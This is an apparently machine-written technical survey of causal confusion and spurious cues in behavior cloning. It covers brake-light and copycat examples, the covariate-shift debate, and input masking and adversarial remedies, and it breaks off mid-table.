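# Offline Inductive Biases Against Spurious Cues in Behavior Cloning

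## Behavior cloning and the cues it can mistake for causes

Behavior cloning trains a machine to act by having it predict what an expert did. The expert may be a human driver, someone guiding a robot arm by remote control, or another program. While the expert performs the task, a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's action at each moment. A learning algorithm then uses these records to fit a *policy*, a function that takes an observation and returns an action, much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces it back to 1964. Many of today's robot policies are trained this way, including vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction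 and output motor commands.

Only some of what the sensors record prompted the expert's action. Other features just tend to be present when the expert acts that way. A policy can predict the expert very well from these *spurious cues*, but it fails when the link between cue and action breaks. This failure is called *causal confusion*. One approach is to collect more or different data. Another is to keep the same recordings and add an *inductive bias*, which is an architecture, penalty or mask that makes the learner choose one policy over another when both fit the demonstrations.

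### The objective, and what happens after training

Suppose the demonstrations consist of $N$ pairs, each an observation $x_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$. Behavior cloning looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible given the observations:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$$

$\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$ when the observation is $x$. If there are only a few possible actions (left, right, brake), the objective is the ordinary classification loss with its sign flipped. For continuous actions such as joint angles, practitioners usually minimize squared error. Either way, the standard check after training is to compute the same loss on held-out demonstrations, which the expert also produced.

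The sum includes only observations that the expert encountered. During a *rollout*, when the policy is in control, its own actions affect what it sees next, and it can drift into situations that are rare or absent in the recordings. This difference between the recorded situations and those the policy encounters is called *covariate shift*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's observations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. One factor of $T$ comes from the $T$ steps at which the policy could first err, and the other from the steps that remain after that error, on each of which it may err again. With a 1% error rate and a 100-step task, the bound allows 100 mistakes, compared with the one expected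 if the error rate stayed at 1% throughout the rollout. This is the worst case, but problems with this quadratic growth do exist.

Covariate shift can hurt even a policy that relies on no spurious cue, because the policy can choose bad actions in unfamiliar states. Causal confusion is a more specific problem in which the policy does rely on such a cue, and the standard example involves a car.

### The brake light

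De Haan and colleagues describe two identical neural networks that learn to drive from the same demonstrations. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, while network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake. Both reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A brakes only when the light is already on.

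The example is an illustration, not an experiment, so the numbers here are made up. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes for 50 of them in a row because a pedestrian has stepped out, and the light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" then matches the driver's action on all but two frames, for an accuracy of 99.8%. The two exceptions are the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after braking, when the light is still on. In a rollout, the light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car never brakes.

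The pedestrian is a *cause* of the action, meaning that adding or removing only the pedestrian would change what the driver does. The light is a spurious cue. It predicts braking because it is an effect of the driver's own earlier braking, and someone who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. Such cues are common in sequential tasks because every action leaves traces in later observations. In one special case, which later work calls the *copycat problem*, the policy infers its previous action from its observation history and repeats it. Other spurious cues have nothing to do with past actions, such as a camera angle that happens to go with one task.

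Notation from causal inference makes the distinction exact. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain it with visits to the doctor. People who visit a doctor are often ill, so the conditional probability $p(\text{illness} \mid \text{visit})$ is high. But making a randomly chosen person visit a doctor does not make that person ill. The probability of illness under such a forced visit is written $p(\text{illness} \mid do(\text{visit}))$, where Judea Pearl's *do* operator means that a variable is set from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it.

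The two quantities of interest for a cloned policy are $p(a \mid x)$, how often the expert took action $a$ when $x$ was observed, and $p(a \mid do(x))$, how often the expert would take it if somebody set $x$ by hand. In the made-up recording, the light is on in 50 frames and the driver is braking in 49 of them, so the probability of braking given the light is 98%. If somebody wired the bulb to a switch and turned it on at arbitrary moments, the driver would still brake at the usual rate of 5%. Behavior cloning estimates $p(a \mid x)$, but de Haan and colleagues argue that a policy needs $p(a \mid do(x))$ to be robust once its own actions determine what it observes.

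In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) disagree that this is a causal problem, because the learner conditions on the whole observation, not just the light. If that observation includes everything the expert responded to, then $p(a \mid do(x))$ and $p(a \mid x)$ are equal for the full $x$, and behavior cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data covering every combination of light and pedestrian. They argue that the failure is covariate shift made worse by feedback, and that it is caused by finite data and policies too restricted to represent the expert.

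In the brake light example, more data does seem to help. Only two frames in a thousand separate the good rule from the bad one, but a thousand times as much driving would supply two thousand such frames. This is little help to anyone with a fixed set of recordings. Spencer and colleagues also grant that when the expert responded to something the recordings leave out, cloning performs poorly however much data there is. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) makes a useful distinction here. Remedies for covariate shift reweight the recorded states, widen their coverage or prepare for the worst mix of them. They change where the imitation loss is measured, but not the recorded association between observation and action.

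### Adding the previous action on purpose

To test whether such a cue does real damage, de Haan and colleagues added one to MountainCar (an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In the "confounded" condition, the observation also contained the expert's previous action. This was one extra number at a position unknown to the learner in MountainCar and Hopper, and a small digit drawn on the screen in the Atari games. In the "original" condition, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game images had no added digit. Architectures and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

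The confounded policies did worse than the original policies on all the tasks, despite having extra inputs. With more demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's reward, while the confounded ones either needed many more demonstrations to get there or never did. Error on held-out expert data did not reveal this gap, because it was near zero for all the policies. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower validation loss than the original but earned less reward when it played, so choosing between policies by validation score can select the worse one.

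The MountainCar data help explain why a learner mistakes a spurious cue for a cause. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. The two real causes in the observation had 0.377 and 0.707 bits of mutual information with the expert's action. The previous action, planted as a spurious cue, had 0.654 bits, so it was more strongly associated with the expert's action than one of the real causes was.

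These experiments show that a planted cue is enough to ruin a policy, but not how often natural observations contain one. De Haan and colleagues looked for evidence on that question in driving results that another group had already published.

### A car that does better without its past

In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained a driving policy in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by cloning the game's own navigation system from 2.5 million frames of its driving. The policy received the view through the windshield and an overhead map of nearby vehicles and pedestrians computed from that view. In some versions, the map also showed the path the car had just taken. Wang and colleagues tested each version at eight locations absent from the training data, with ten rollouts of about ten minutes of game time at each. The game took over whenever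 the car got stuck.

| Overhead map | Own past path shown | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel up | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Direction of travel up | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| North up | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |
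| North up | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |

"Perplexity" here is a negative log-likelihood, so it can fall below 1, and lower is better. When the policy could see its past path, it predicted the expert more accurately (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989) but drove little more than half as far between interventions (144.92 against 268.95). The same pattern appeared when the map was oriented with north up.

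de Haan and colleagues, who reproduce the first two rows, read them as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. That reading is plausible, but the table shows a symptom, and nobody altered the displayed path during a drive to check that the policy was following it. Wang and colleagues themselves blamed behavior cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data. The spreads on the collision counts are also wide. What makes the result hard to wave away is that the training data already included a partial remedy for covariate shift. Every 30 seconds the researchers had added noise to the expert's controls, so that the recordings would contain recoveries from errors, and the policy with history still drove worse.

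### What "offline" rules out

The best-known remedy is to ask the expert for more labels. In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, the learner trains on the demonstrations and then acts. The expert labels the situations it reaches with the action he or she would have taken, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. After a few rounds, the data include moments when the light is off and the expert's label is "brake". The drawback is that labeling takes the expert's time. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match the rewards that their own method reached with far fewer.

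That method searches over possible sets of causes and also interacts with the world, either by querying the expert or by running candidate policies in the environment and keeping those that earn the most reward. An *offline* method uses only the recorded demonstrations, though it may edit or reweight them. It cannot query the expert, run trials guided by a reward, or collect new demonstrations to break a suspicious link. It also cannot run the learner in a simulator during training, which Spencer and colleagues propose.

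These restrictions are sometimes unavoidable. A car that learns by watching a human driver will get into dangerous situations halfway through training, and de Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put the driver in those situations to see what he or she would do. Labelling on the fly is also hard because, according to Spencer and colleagues, people must make quick control decisions without feeling the consequences. Trial runs on a physical robot are risky, take up staff time, and require someone to write a reward function first.

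The restrictions cause a problem that no inductive bias can remove. Spencer and colleagues hold that if the expert never visited a situation and the policy class cannot represent the expert exactly, compounding errors are unavoidable without access to the expert. For example, a bias that keeps a policy from relying on the brake light still can't teach it to recover from a skid that is missing from the demonstrations.

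### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Causal confusion persists even with much larger models and datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model with extensive robot pretraining, on two small sets of real demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they gave the robot the second instruction under the first camera, it carried out the first task, because its actions depended on the viewpoint, not the instruction. Success on such swapped combinations was 20%. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised it to 75%, but this required new data. Generating the missing camera views artificially from the existing images raised it to 55%. This method is offline because it needs no new demonstrations, but it requires knowing in advance that the viewpoint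 is the problem.

Adding past observations can still hurt performance. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested real robots on four tasks that require memory, so this history ought to help. Adding it naively lowered success on two tasks, from 11.1% to 0.0% when the robot had to search drawers for a key and from 40.0% to 25.0% when it had to scoop marshmallows. Success on the other two improved, and the average fell only from 14.4% to 12.8%. The failures look like replay, since some robots made the motion of dropping marshmallows with nothing in the gripper. Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to poor coverage of the possible histories, which is close to the 2021 finite-data diagnosis.

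*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) moved the requested object in a simulated scene, put another object in its place and left the instruction unchanged. Of six vision-language-action models, five closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. When the researchers instead kept the scene and asked for a different object, three of the models, including π0.5, mostly went to that object's old training location. The instruction is a legitimate cause of the action and only its link to a fixed place is spurious, so one cannot simply delete the instruction from the input.

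*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, studies a robot that improves while an operator corrects it. The method leaves a large base model unchanged and trains a small network to output a correction, which the system adds to the base model's action. The training target is the operator's action minus the base action, so if the network receives the base action as an input, as in the obvious design, it can cancel that action exactly and must then learn the whole task from a handful of corrections. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the correction network lowered success to 40.0% when the base action was an input and raised it to 95.0% when it was not.

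The method relies on live corrections, so it is not offline, but the paper's survey of earlier work also applies to offline methods. Guo and colleagues list driving policies that wrongly rely on speed, copycat policies, distracting objects and camera viewpoints, and write that each instance "has so far needed its own fix" or else resource-intensive queries to the expert. They add that nobody has shown that any of these fixes transfers to another instance. Their own fix is also specific to one instance, since it removes an input they had already identified as the source of the problem.

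## When demonstrations leave the spurious cue undetermined

In a simplified version of the brake light example, we can work out exactly which rules fit the recordings, which is hard to do with real robots and games. A pedestrian is either in the road or not, and this changes with probability 0.05 at each time step, so over a long drive the pedestrian is there half the time. The expert brakes exactly when the pedestrian is there. The brake light shows the expert's previous action, so it matches the current action unless the pedestrian has just appeared or left, which happens 5% of the time. The policy receives one frame at a time, containing the pedestrian and the light, and decides whether to brake.

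### Clips in which nothing changes

Suppose someone cuts the drive into short clips and none of them contains a flip. With ten separate clips of five frames each, the chance of this is about 8%. The pedestrian and the light are then either both present or both absent in every frame. Four rules fit the data perfectly: brake for the pedestrian, brake for the light, brake only if both are present, and brake if either is present.

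The rules behave differently once the policy drives. If the light is off at the start, the pedestrian rule matches the expert, while the light rule and the rule that requires both cues never brake. The "either" rule brakes for the first pedestrian, but braking turns on the light, so it never stops braking.

More clips of the same kind would not help, because the rules differ only on combinations of cues that these clips lack. Every learning algorithm affects what the model does on those combinations, even if nobody designed it to. For example, logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, which here are the two cues, each coded as +1 or −1. If both weights start at zero, training gives the cues equal weight, because they always agree in the clips. When they disagree during a rollout, the weighted inputs cancel and the model predicts a 50% probability of braking.

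### A pedestrian whom the camera misreads

Now suppose the recordings include many flips, but the learner has a poor camera. The camera's reading of the pedestrian is correct 90% of the time, with independent errors, while the expert still sees perfectly.

Log-odds are a convenient way to combine two imperfect clues. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$. Here the two clues err independently and braking is as likely as not beforehand, so their log-odds simply add, with a minus sign for a clue that points to not braking:

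$$\text{light: } \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94 \qquad\qquad \text{reading: } \log\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20$$

When the reading shows a pedestrian and the light is off, the probability that the expert is braking is only 32%, so the most accurate policy doesn't brake. The two clues disagree in 14% of the expert's frames, and in those frames the light is right about twice as often as the reading (9.5% of all frames against 4.5%). Always following the light scores 95% on held-out demonstrations, while always following the reading scores 90%. No amount of data changes this. Adding earlier frames doesn't either, because the light already shows whether the pedestrian was there one step ago, and older information doesn't improve the prediction.

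If the light is off at the start, the policy that follows it never brakes, so it agrees with the expert only when the road is clear, which is half the time. The policy that ignores the light is still right 90% of the time. A policy that samples its actions from the learned probabilities avoids getting stuck but is right only 82% of the time.

While the expert drives, a lit lamp is good evidence that a pedestrian was there a moment ago. Once the policy takes over the pedal, the lamp stops being informative because it shows only what the policy just did.

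Small changes in the numbers can switch which cue the most accurate policy follows. If the camera is right 96% of the time, that policy follows the camera's reading. Doubling the frame rate favors the light instead, because pedestrians come and go less often between frames. The light would then be right about 97.4% of the time, and the most accurate policy would follow the camera only if the camera were right more often than that.

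Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found similar thresholds in a game with five levers, one of which is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one, but the learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull. A cloned policy that uses the full history treats its own earlier pulls as if the expert had made them. If the expert and the feedback are each wrong 10% of the time, a pull by the expert favors that lever over any given alternative by 36 to 1 (0.9 against 0.025), while negative feedback counts against it by only 9 to 1. The policy therefore pulls a lever at random and then keeps pulling it. Where this happened, the policy did no better than chance, one in five, even after 2,000 pulls. A slight change in either error rate could determine whether cloning matched the expert or failed in this way. Methods that let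 the learner act during training matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that ruling out this kind of repetition requires such interaction, and that offline remedies therefore lack strong guarantees. The warning is fair, but in the brake light example, a designer who knows to hide the light raises agreement with the expert from 50% to 90% without any interaction.

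### A clear view and enough flips

In the final case, the learner has a perfect camera and recordings that include flips, so only the pedestrian rule fits every frame. A frame in which the pedestrian has just appeared rules out the light rule and the rule that requires both, and a frame in which the pedestrian has just left rules out the "either" rule. A learner choosing among these four rules needs only two flips, which take about 40 frames on average. A neural network trained on images must also find the pedestrian among thousands of pixels, so it may need far more data, but in this case more data does lead to the right rule.

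### Mistaken causes or covariate shift?

The dispute over diagnosis from the earlier brake light example looks different in each of these situations. Both sides accept that the policy's actions change what it observes, but they disagree about what the learner got wrong.

De Haan and colleagues hold that only the link between the causes and the action stays the same when the driver changes, so they want the learner to estimate $p(a \mid do(x))$. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a model that estimates this correctly for every $x$ must have identified the correct causes.

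Spencer and colleagues instead blame limited data or an overly simple policy, because they assume the observation contains everything the expert responded to. They cite Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, who proved in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) that cloning matches the expert's performance if the learner observes all the direct causes of the action and no unrecorded variable affects both the action and something else in the system.

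With the perfect camera, these conditions hold and Spencer and colleagues are right that data is the cure. With the poor camera, they don't hold. Write $r=1$ when the reading shows a pedestrian and $\ell=0$ when the light is off. Then

$$p(\text{brake} \mid r=1,\ \ell=0) = 0.32 \qquad\qquad p(\text{brake} \mid r=1,\ do(\ell=0)) = 0.90$$

If someone switches the light off by hand, it no longer provides evidence, so only the reading does. Cloning learns the first number, but a policy that controls the light needs the second.

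The two diagnoses also suggest different remedies. One correction that Spencer and colleagues propose for covariate shift reweights each recorded frame by how much more often the learner encounters it than the expert did. The policy that never brakes gets a reading of "pedestrian" with the light off in 50% of its frames, compared with 7% for the expert, so these frames receive about seven times their usual weight. But the weight is the same whether or not the expert was braking, so the share of braking among them stays at 32%. Reweighting helps when a policy is too simple to fit every kind of frame and fits some at the expense of others, but it can't help a policy that already fits them all.

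| Recordings | More of the same data | Reweighting frames | Hiding the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips without flips | No effect | No effect, since the missing combinations have no frames to reweight | Gives the right rule |
| Misread pedestrian | No effect | No effect on a flexible policy | Raises agreement with the expert from 50% to 90% |
| Clear view, with flips | Gives the right rule | Can emphasize the few informative frames | Gives the right rule from less data |

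Experiments support both diagnoses. Spencer and colleagues ran plain cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 expert trajectories each, and in nearly every case it came within the expert's margin of error. On MountainCar, for instance, it scored −107.8 against the expert's −99.6 ± 10.9. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and others had found cloning weak, using stronger optimization and different model classes, and report reasonable results. This suggests that some reported failures came from poor training. However, the scores they print are for standard tasks, which they call too easy to reveal the problems seen on real robots.

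*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* separates the two failures more clearly. In one of its tasks, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze using a compass disturbed by a hidden wind. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, but the wind changes at deployment. Methods that used all the observations, including the compass, almost never reached the goal. Cloning from only the correct inputs reached 88.9% of the expert's performance in a medium maze, where successful runs took about 300 steps, and 71.2% in a large one, where they took about 700. With a humanoid robot, whose successful runs took more than 1,000 steps, it reached only 30.8%. The humanoid is also harder to control, so run length may not explain the whole drop, but removing the spurious cue did not stop small errors from compounding.

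Guo and colleagues argue against the finite-data diagnosis in a different way. They prove that training a correction network that can cancel the base model's action is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, and they conclude that no amount of data removes this shortcut. More data does leave the shortcut in place, but cloning the operator from scratch would work given enough corrections. The shortcut does damage because there are only a handful of corrections, which is closer to what Spencer and colleagues say.

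*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) separates distribution shifts caused by the learner's actions from those caused by changes in the environment or its sensors, and focuses on the second kind. For example, a driver may judge how slippery the road is, while the recordings contain only noisy signs of it, such as wheel slip. If the sensors or road conditions then change, cloning can remain biased no matter how much data it had, and leaving out the noisy measurements does not reliably fix this. In the brake light example, the camera stays the same and the policy itself causes the shift, but both problems begin with an imperfect measurement of something the expert knew.

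Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the demonstrations show clearly enough what the expert responded to. If they do, "covariate shift" is a fair description and better coverage is the natural remedy. Otherwise, a learner can fit the demonstrations as well as possible and still rely on the wrong cue.

### When the expert sees something the learner does not

A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded variable that affects both the expert's action and another relevant variable, such as an observation or the outcome. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give the example of drones that film highway traffic from above. The footage shows each car's speed and position but not its tail lights, which the driver behind responds to. Unlike the dashboard light, the tail lights are a real cause of braking, but they are missing from the data.

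They also construct a small case in which an imitator can do no better than chance. Every variable is 0 or 1, and the right action depends on whether the recorded traffic situation and the hidden tail light have the same value. The expert sees both and always earns a reward of 1. Given only the traffic, the expert's actions look like coin flips. A perfect clone reproduces those coin flips and earns 0.5 on average, and no other policy based on the traffic alone can do better. Preferring some recorded features over others doesn't help, because none of them reveals the tail light's value.

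A spurious but visible cue is easier to handle because the recordings also contain the cause, and the learner only has to rely on the cause instead. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, show that the brake light can be written as a case of hidden confounding, with the hazard on the road as the hidden variable. But they stress that the practical problem is different, since de Haan and others assume that the hazard is somewhere in the observation. They also distinguish information that only the expert has from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. In their airline example, the experts who set ticket prices know about seasonal demand, but the final price also depends on fluctuating operating costs that they don't know about.

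The misread pedestrian example involves both problems, because the light is a visible spurious cue and the true cause is partly hidden. Hiding the light makes the policy rely on what the camera captures, but the remaining 10% of errors come from the camera itself, so a preference for the right cue cannot remove them. Methods for hidden confounders have to assume more about the causal structure, such as which variables affect which or how long hidden noise lasts.

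### What a designer can know in advance

When the recordings don't determine which cue the policy should use, the designer has to supply advance knowledge, most directly by specifying which cue is spurious. A designer who knows that the dashboard light is spurious can mask it, and this works in all three versions of the example. But identifying the spurious cue is difficult, because a camera image contains many features that nobody has listed.

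A designer may instead know of groups of recordings between which the cue's link to the action differs. If some of the cars had a faulty brake light, the light would predict braking well in one group and poorly in the other, while the pedestrian would predict it equally well in both. The designer doesn't have to identify the light as the spurious cue, but must know which group each recording belongs to, because without these labels it is generally impossible to tell which links are stable.

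Another kind of knowledge is how to divide the input into separate cues. A method that switches features on and off works only if the light and the pedestrian are separate features. De Haan and colleagues tested this by mixing MountainCar's three inputs, so that each number combined the real causes with the previous action, which they had added as a spurious cue. Their search for the causes then earned lower rewards, −145 instead of −137 after 30 trial runs and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries. For images, researchers usually hope that objects are the right units.

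Designers can also make statistical assumptions about causes, for instance that only a few features matter or that certain patterns of independence in the data reveal what causes what. A full causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which, is a much stronger assumption. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* relies on one to exclude the compass.

Finally, the designer can use another model to supply the missing information, for example a pretrained vision-language model that identifies which objects matter for the task. This approach depends on whether that model is right about the task. Human gaze can provide a similar hint, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses it to steer a cloned policy toward the relevant parts of the image.

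Each of these can be wrong, which may lead a method to remove a real cause. Suppose the designer groups the recordings by weather, and the camera reads the pedestrian correctly 90% of the time on clear days but only 80% of the time in fog. The light matches the action 95% of the time in both. A method that keeps only cues that predict the action equally well in both groups would keep the light and discard the pedestrian.

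Naming a cue as spurious carries the same risk. Previous actions are usually suspected in behavior cloning, but Spencer and colleagues point out that depending on them is often essential, either for smooth motion or for hysteresis, where the right action depends on what came before. A driver halfway through overtaking should usually finish, even if the same view of the road would not justify starting. Statistical assumptions can also go wrong. A common one, called faithfulness, would lead a standard test to reject both real causes in de Haan and colleagues' MountainCar data.

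## Removing a cue that is known in advance

A designer who knows which cue is spurious can try to remove it from the policy's inputs. This is easy when the cue appears in its own part of the image, like a lamp on a dashboard, but harder when an input that reveals the cue also carries information the policy needs. For example, two video frames taken a moment apart show how fast the car in front is approaching, which a single frame doesn't, but they can also reveal whether the driver was just braking. Remedies range from hiding such an input entirely to removing only the part that reveals the cue.

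### Hiding an input, always or at random

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a driving network for Waymo on about 60 days of recorded human driving. The network received top-down drawings of the road, traffic lights and other vehicles, along with a trail of dots marking the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. It could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the dots showed the car already slowing down, and then it would never stop when driving by itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore erased all of the trail except the current position in a random half of the training examples, so that the network had to use the sign to predict a stop in those examples.

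This is a form of *dropout*, the random blanking of inputs during training. It is less restrictive than a permanent mask because the network can still use the trail when present, but this also weakens the guarantee. A flexible network can learn one rule for examples with a trail and another for examples without, then apply the first when driving. In the earlier example of the misread pedestrian, suppose the designer hides the light in half of the training frames. If the network can tell a hidden light from one that is off, the most accurate policy still follows the light whenever it is visible.

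Bansal and colleagues didn't measure what dropout contributed, since every version they tested had it. In a more direct test, their final network behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenarios, both with a stop sign in the drawings and without it. But that network also had other training changes, including synthetic recoveries from errors and penalties for collisions. The version with dropout alone failed to recover in all 20 scenarios where it started off-center, so dropout did not fix covariate shift.

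Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, compared a permanent mask with dropout on nuPlan, a dataset of 1,300 hours of human driving with a simulator. Their planner, PlanTF, outputs the car's path for the next eight seconds. Two scores out of 100 measure how well this path matches the human's and how well the planner drives in 15-second rollouts among vehicles that replay their recorded movements.

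| What the planner receives about its own car | Match with the human's path | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 |
| The same, plus current speed, acceleration and steering angle | 88.55 | 83.19 |
| The same, with dropout on the added readings | 87.07 | 86.48 |

Giving the planner the car's past motion produced the closest match to the human driver but by far the worst driving. Removing past motion left another shortcut, because speed, acceleration and steering angle also partly reveal what the driver is already doing. When Cheng and colleagues increased the steering angle in one left-turn scene, the planner's path left the road. Applying dropout, which hid each of these readings with 75% probability during training, made the plan less sensitive to them. On scenarios chosen for their difficulty, the planner with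 dropout scored 72.68, while one given only position and heading scored 68.44, so the readings seem worth including. The size of dropout's benefit is less certain, because the paper reports 83.19 for the planner without dropout in one comparison and 77.28 in another.

The same experiments are relevant to the dispute about covariate shift. A common remedy is to nudge the car off its recorded path and train the planner to return. One set of such changes raised the driving score from 71.86 to 81.35 for the planner given only position and heading, but the planner given past motion stayed at about 65. This suggests that training a planner to recover from errors helps little while it is extrapolating its own past motion.

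*PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) applies the idea to other vehicles. A planner may slow down because the cars around it are slowing down, without responding to the red light ahead. *PLUTO* uses the recording to identify vehicles that don't interact with the car in the near future, deletes them, and keeps the human's path as the training target. It also creates scenes in which vehicles that do matter, such as those directly ahead, are deleted. The human's path may no longer be right in these scenes, so they are used only as contrasts, with an extra loss that pushes their representation away from that of the original scene. *AlignDrive* (2026) objects that such deletions influence planning only indirectly. That is fair for the contrast scenes, but the scenes with only irrelevant vehicles deleted enter the imitation loss directly.

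In *CarPlanner* (2025), randomly hiding the car's past positions and current speed modestly raised a cloned planner's driving score, from 91.51 to 92.72. When the researchers trained the planner by reinforcement learning, the same dropout lowered its score from 94.07 to 89.51. They conclude that learning from a reward already resolves causal confusion. But they also report that dropout harmed the network's estimates of future reward, so it may instead have lowered the score by hiding information those estimates needed.

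### The copycat problem

These planners can work without their own history partly because they still receive the map and the recent movements of other vehicles. A robot that observes only its joint positions loses more without its history, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Two frames are enough to infer its speed, but usually also its previous action.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect a policy to repeat its previous action when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the previous action is easy to recover from the observation history. Their example is a car waiting at a red light that turns green. A policy that repeats its previous action gets only one step of the demonstration wrong, where the driver switches from brake to throttle,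 but when it drives the car itself, it keeps braking and never sets off.

To check whether cloned policies repeat themselves, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six simulated robots, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Under some cloned policies, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never started moving.

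Predictable actions are not conclusive evidence of copying. One reviewer, in the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of this paper, noted that cloning tends to average over noisy demonstrations, which would also make actions more predictable. The reviewer suggested comparing the policy with one that receives only one frame and so can't infer its previous action.

### Removing only what the current action does not explain

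Wen and colleagues' remedy trains three networks together. An *encoder* $E$ turns the recent observations into a list of numbers $e_t$, called the representation. A *decoder* $F$ predicts the expert's current action $a_t$ from $e_t$, and $E$ and $F$ together form the policy. An *adversary* $D$ predicts the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$. Training alternates between improving $D$'s predictions and changing the encoder so that $D$'s predictions get worse while $F$'s stay accurate. The finished policy doesn't use $D$.

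If $D$ received only $e_t$, this procedure would remove too much. In the simplified drive from earlier, the expert brakes half the time and the action changes with probability 0.05 at each step. The previous action therefore carries 1 bit of information. For someone who already knows the current action, the remaining uncertainty about the previous one is

$$H(a_{t-1} \mid a_t) = -0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

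The two actions thus share about 0.71 bits, and only 0.29 bits are specific to the past.

Removing the whole bit would ruin the policy. If the representation contains no information about the previous action, the policy's output agrees with that action half the time. The expert's current action differs from the previous one only 5% of the time, so the policy can match the expert at most 55% of the time.

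This is why Wen and colleagues also give the adversary the expert's current action. $D$ can then get the shared 0.71 bits from that action, so removing them from $e_t$ would not make $D$'s predictions worse. A representation that contains only the pedestrian incurs no extra penalty, because once the current action is known, the pedestrian's presence adds no information about the previous action. The brake light provides the other 0.29 bits, so a representation that contains it does incur an extra penalty.

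The method also includes an *information bottleneck*, which discourages the representation from carrying any detail it doesn't need. For each number in $e_t$, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. A penalty called the KL divergence grows as the distribution departs from a standard normal one, which would carry no information about the observation. The full objective is

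$$\min_{E,F}\ \max_{D}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t), a_t)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_t, a_t),\, a_{t-1}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error and $\mu_t$ is the mean of $e_t$. The first term is ordinary cloning and the second is the bottleneck. The third is the adversary's error with a minus sign, so $D$ raises the total by predicting well and $E$ lowers it by making $D$ predict badly. Wen and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.001$ for every robot.

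### Results on six simulated robots

The six tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning with access to the full state. Wen and colleagues removed velocities and external forces from the learner's observations, so it had to infer speed from two successive frames. The table shows the average reward over five training runs.

| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, dropout on the past | Two frames, full method | Expert |
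|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 830 | 2150 | 2348 |
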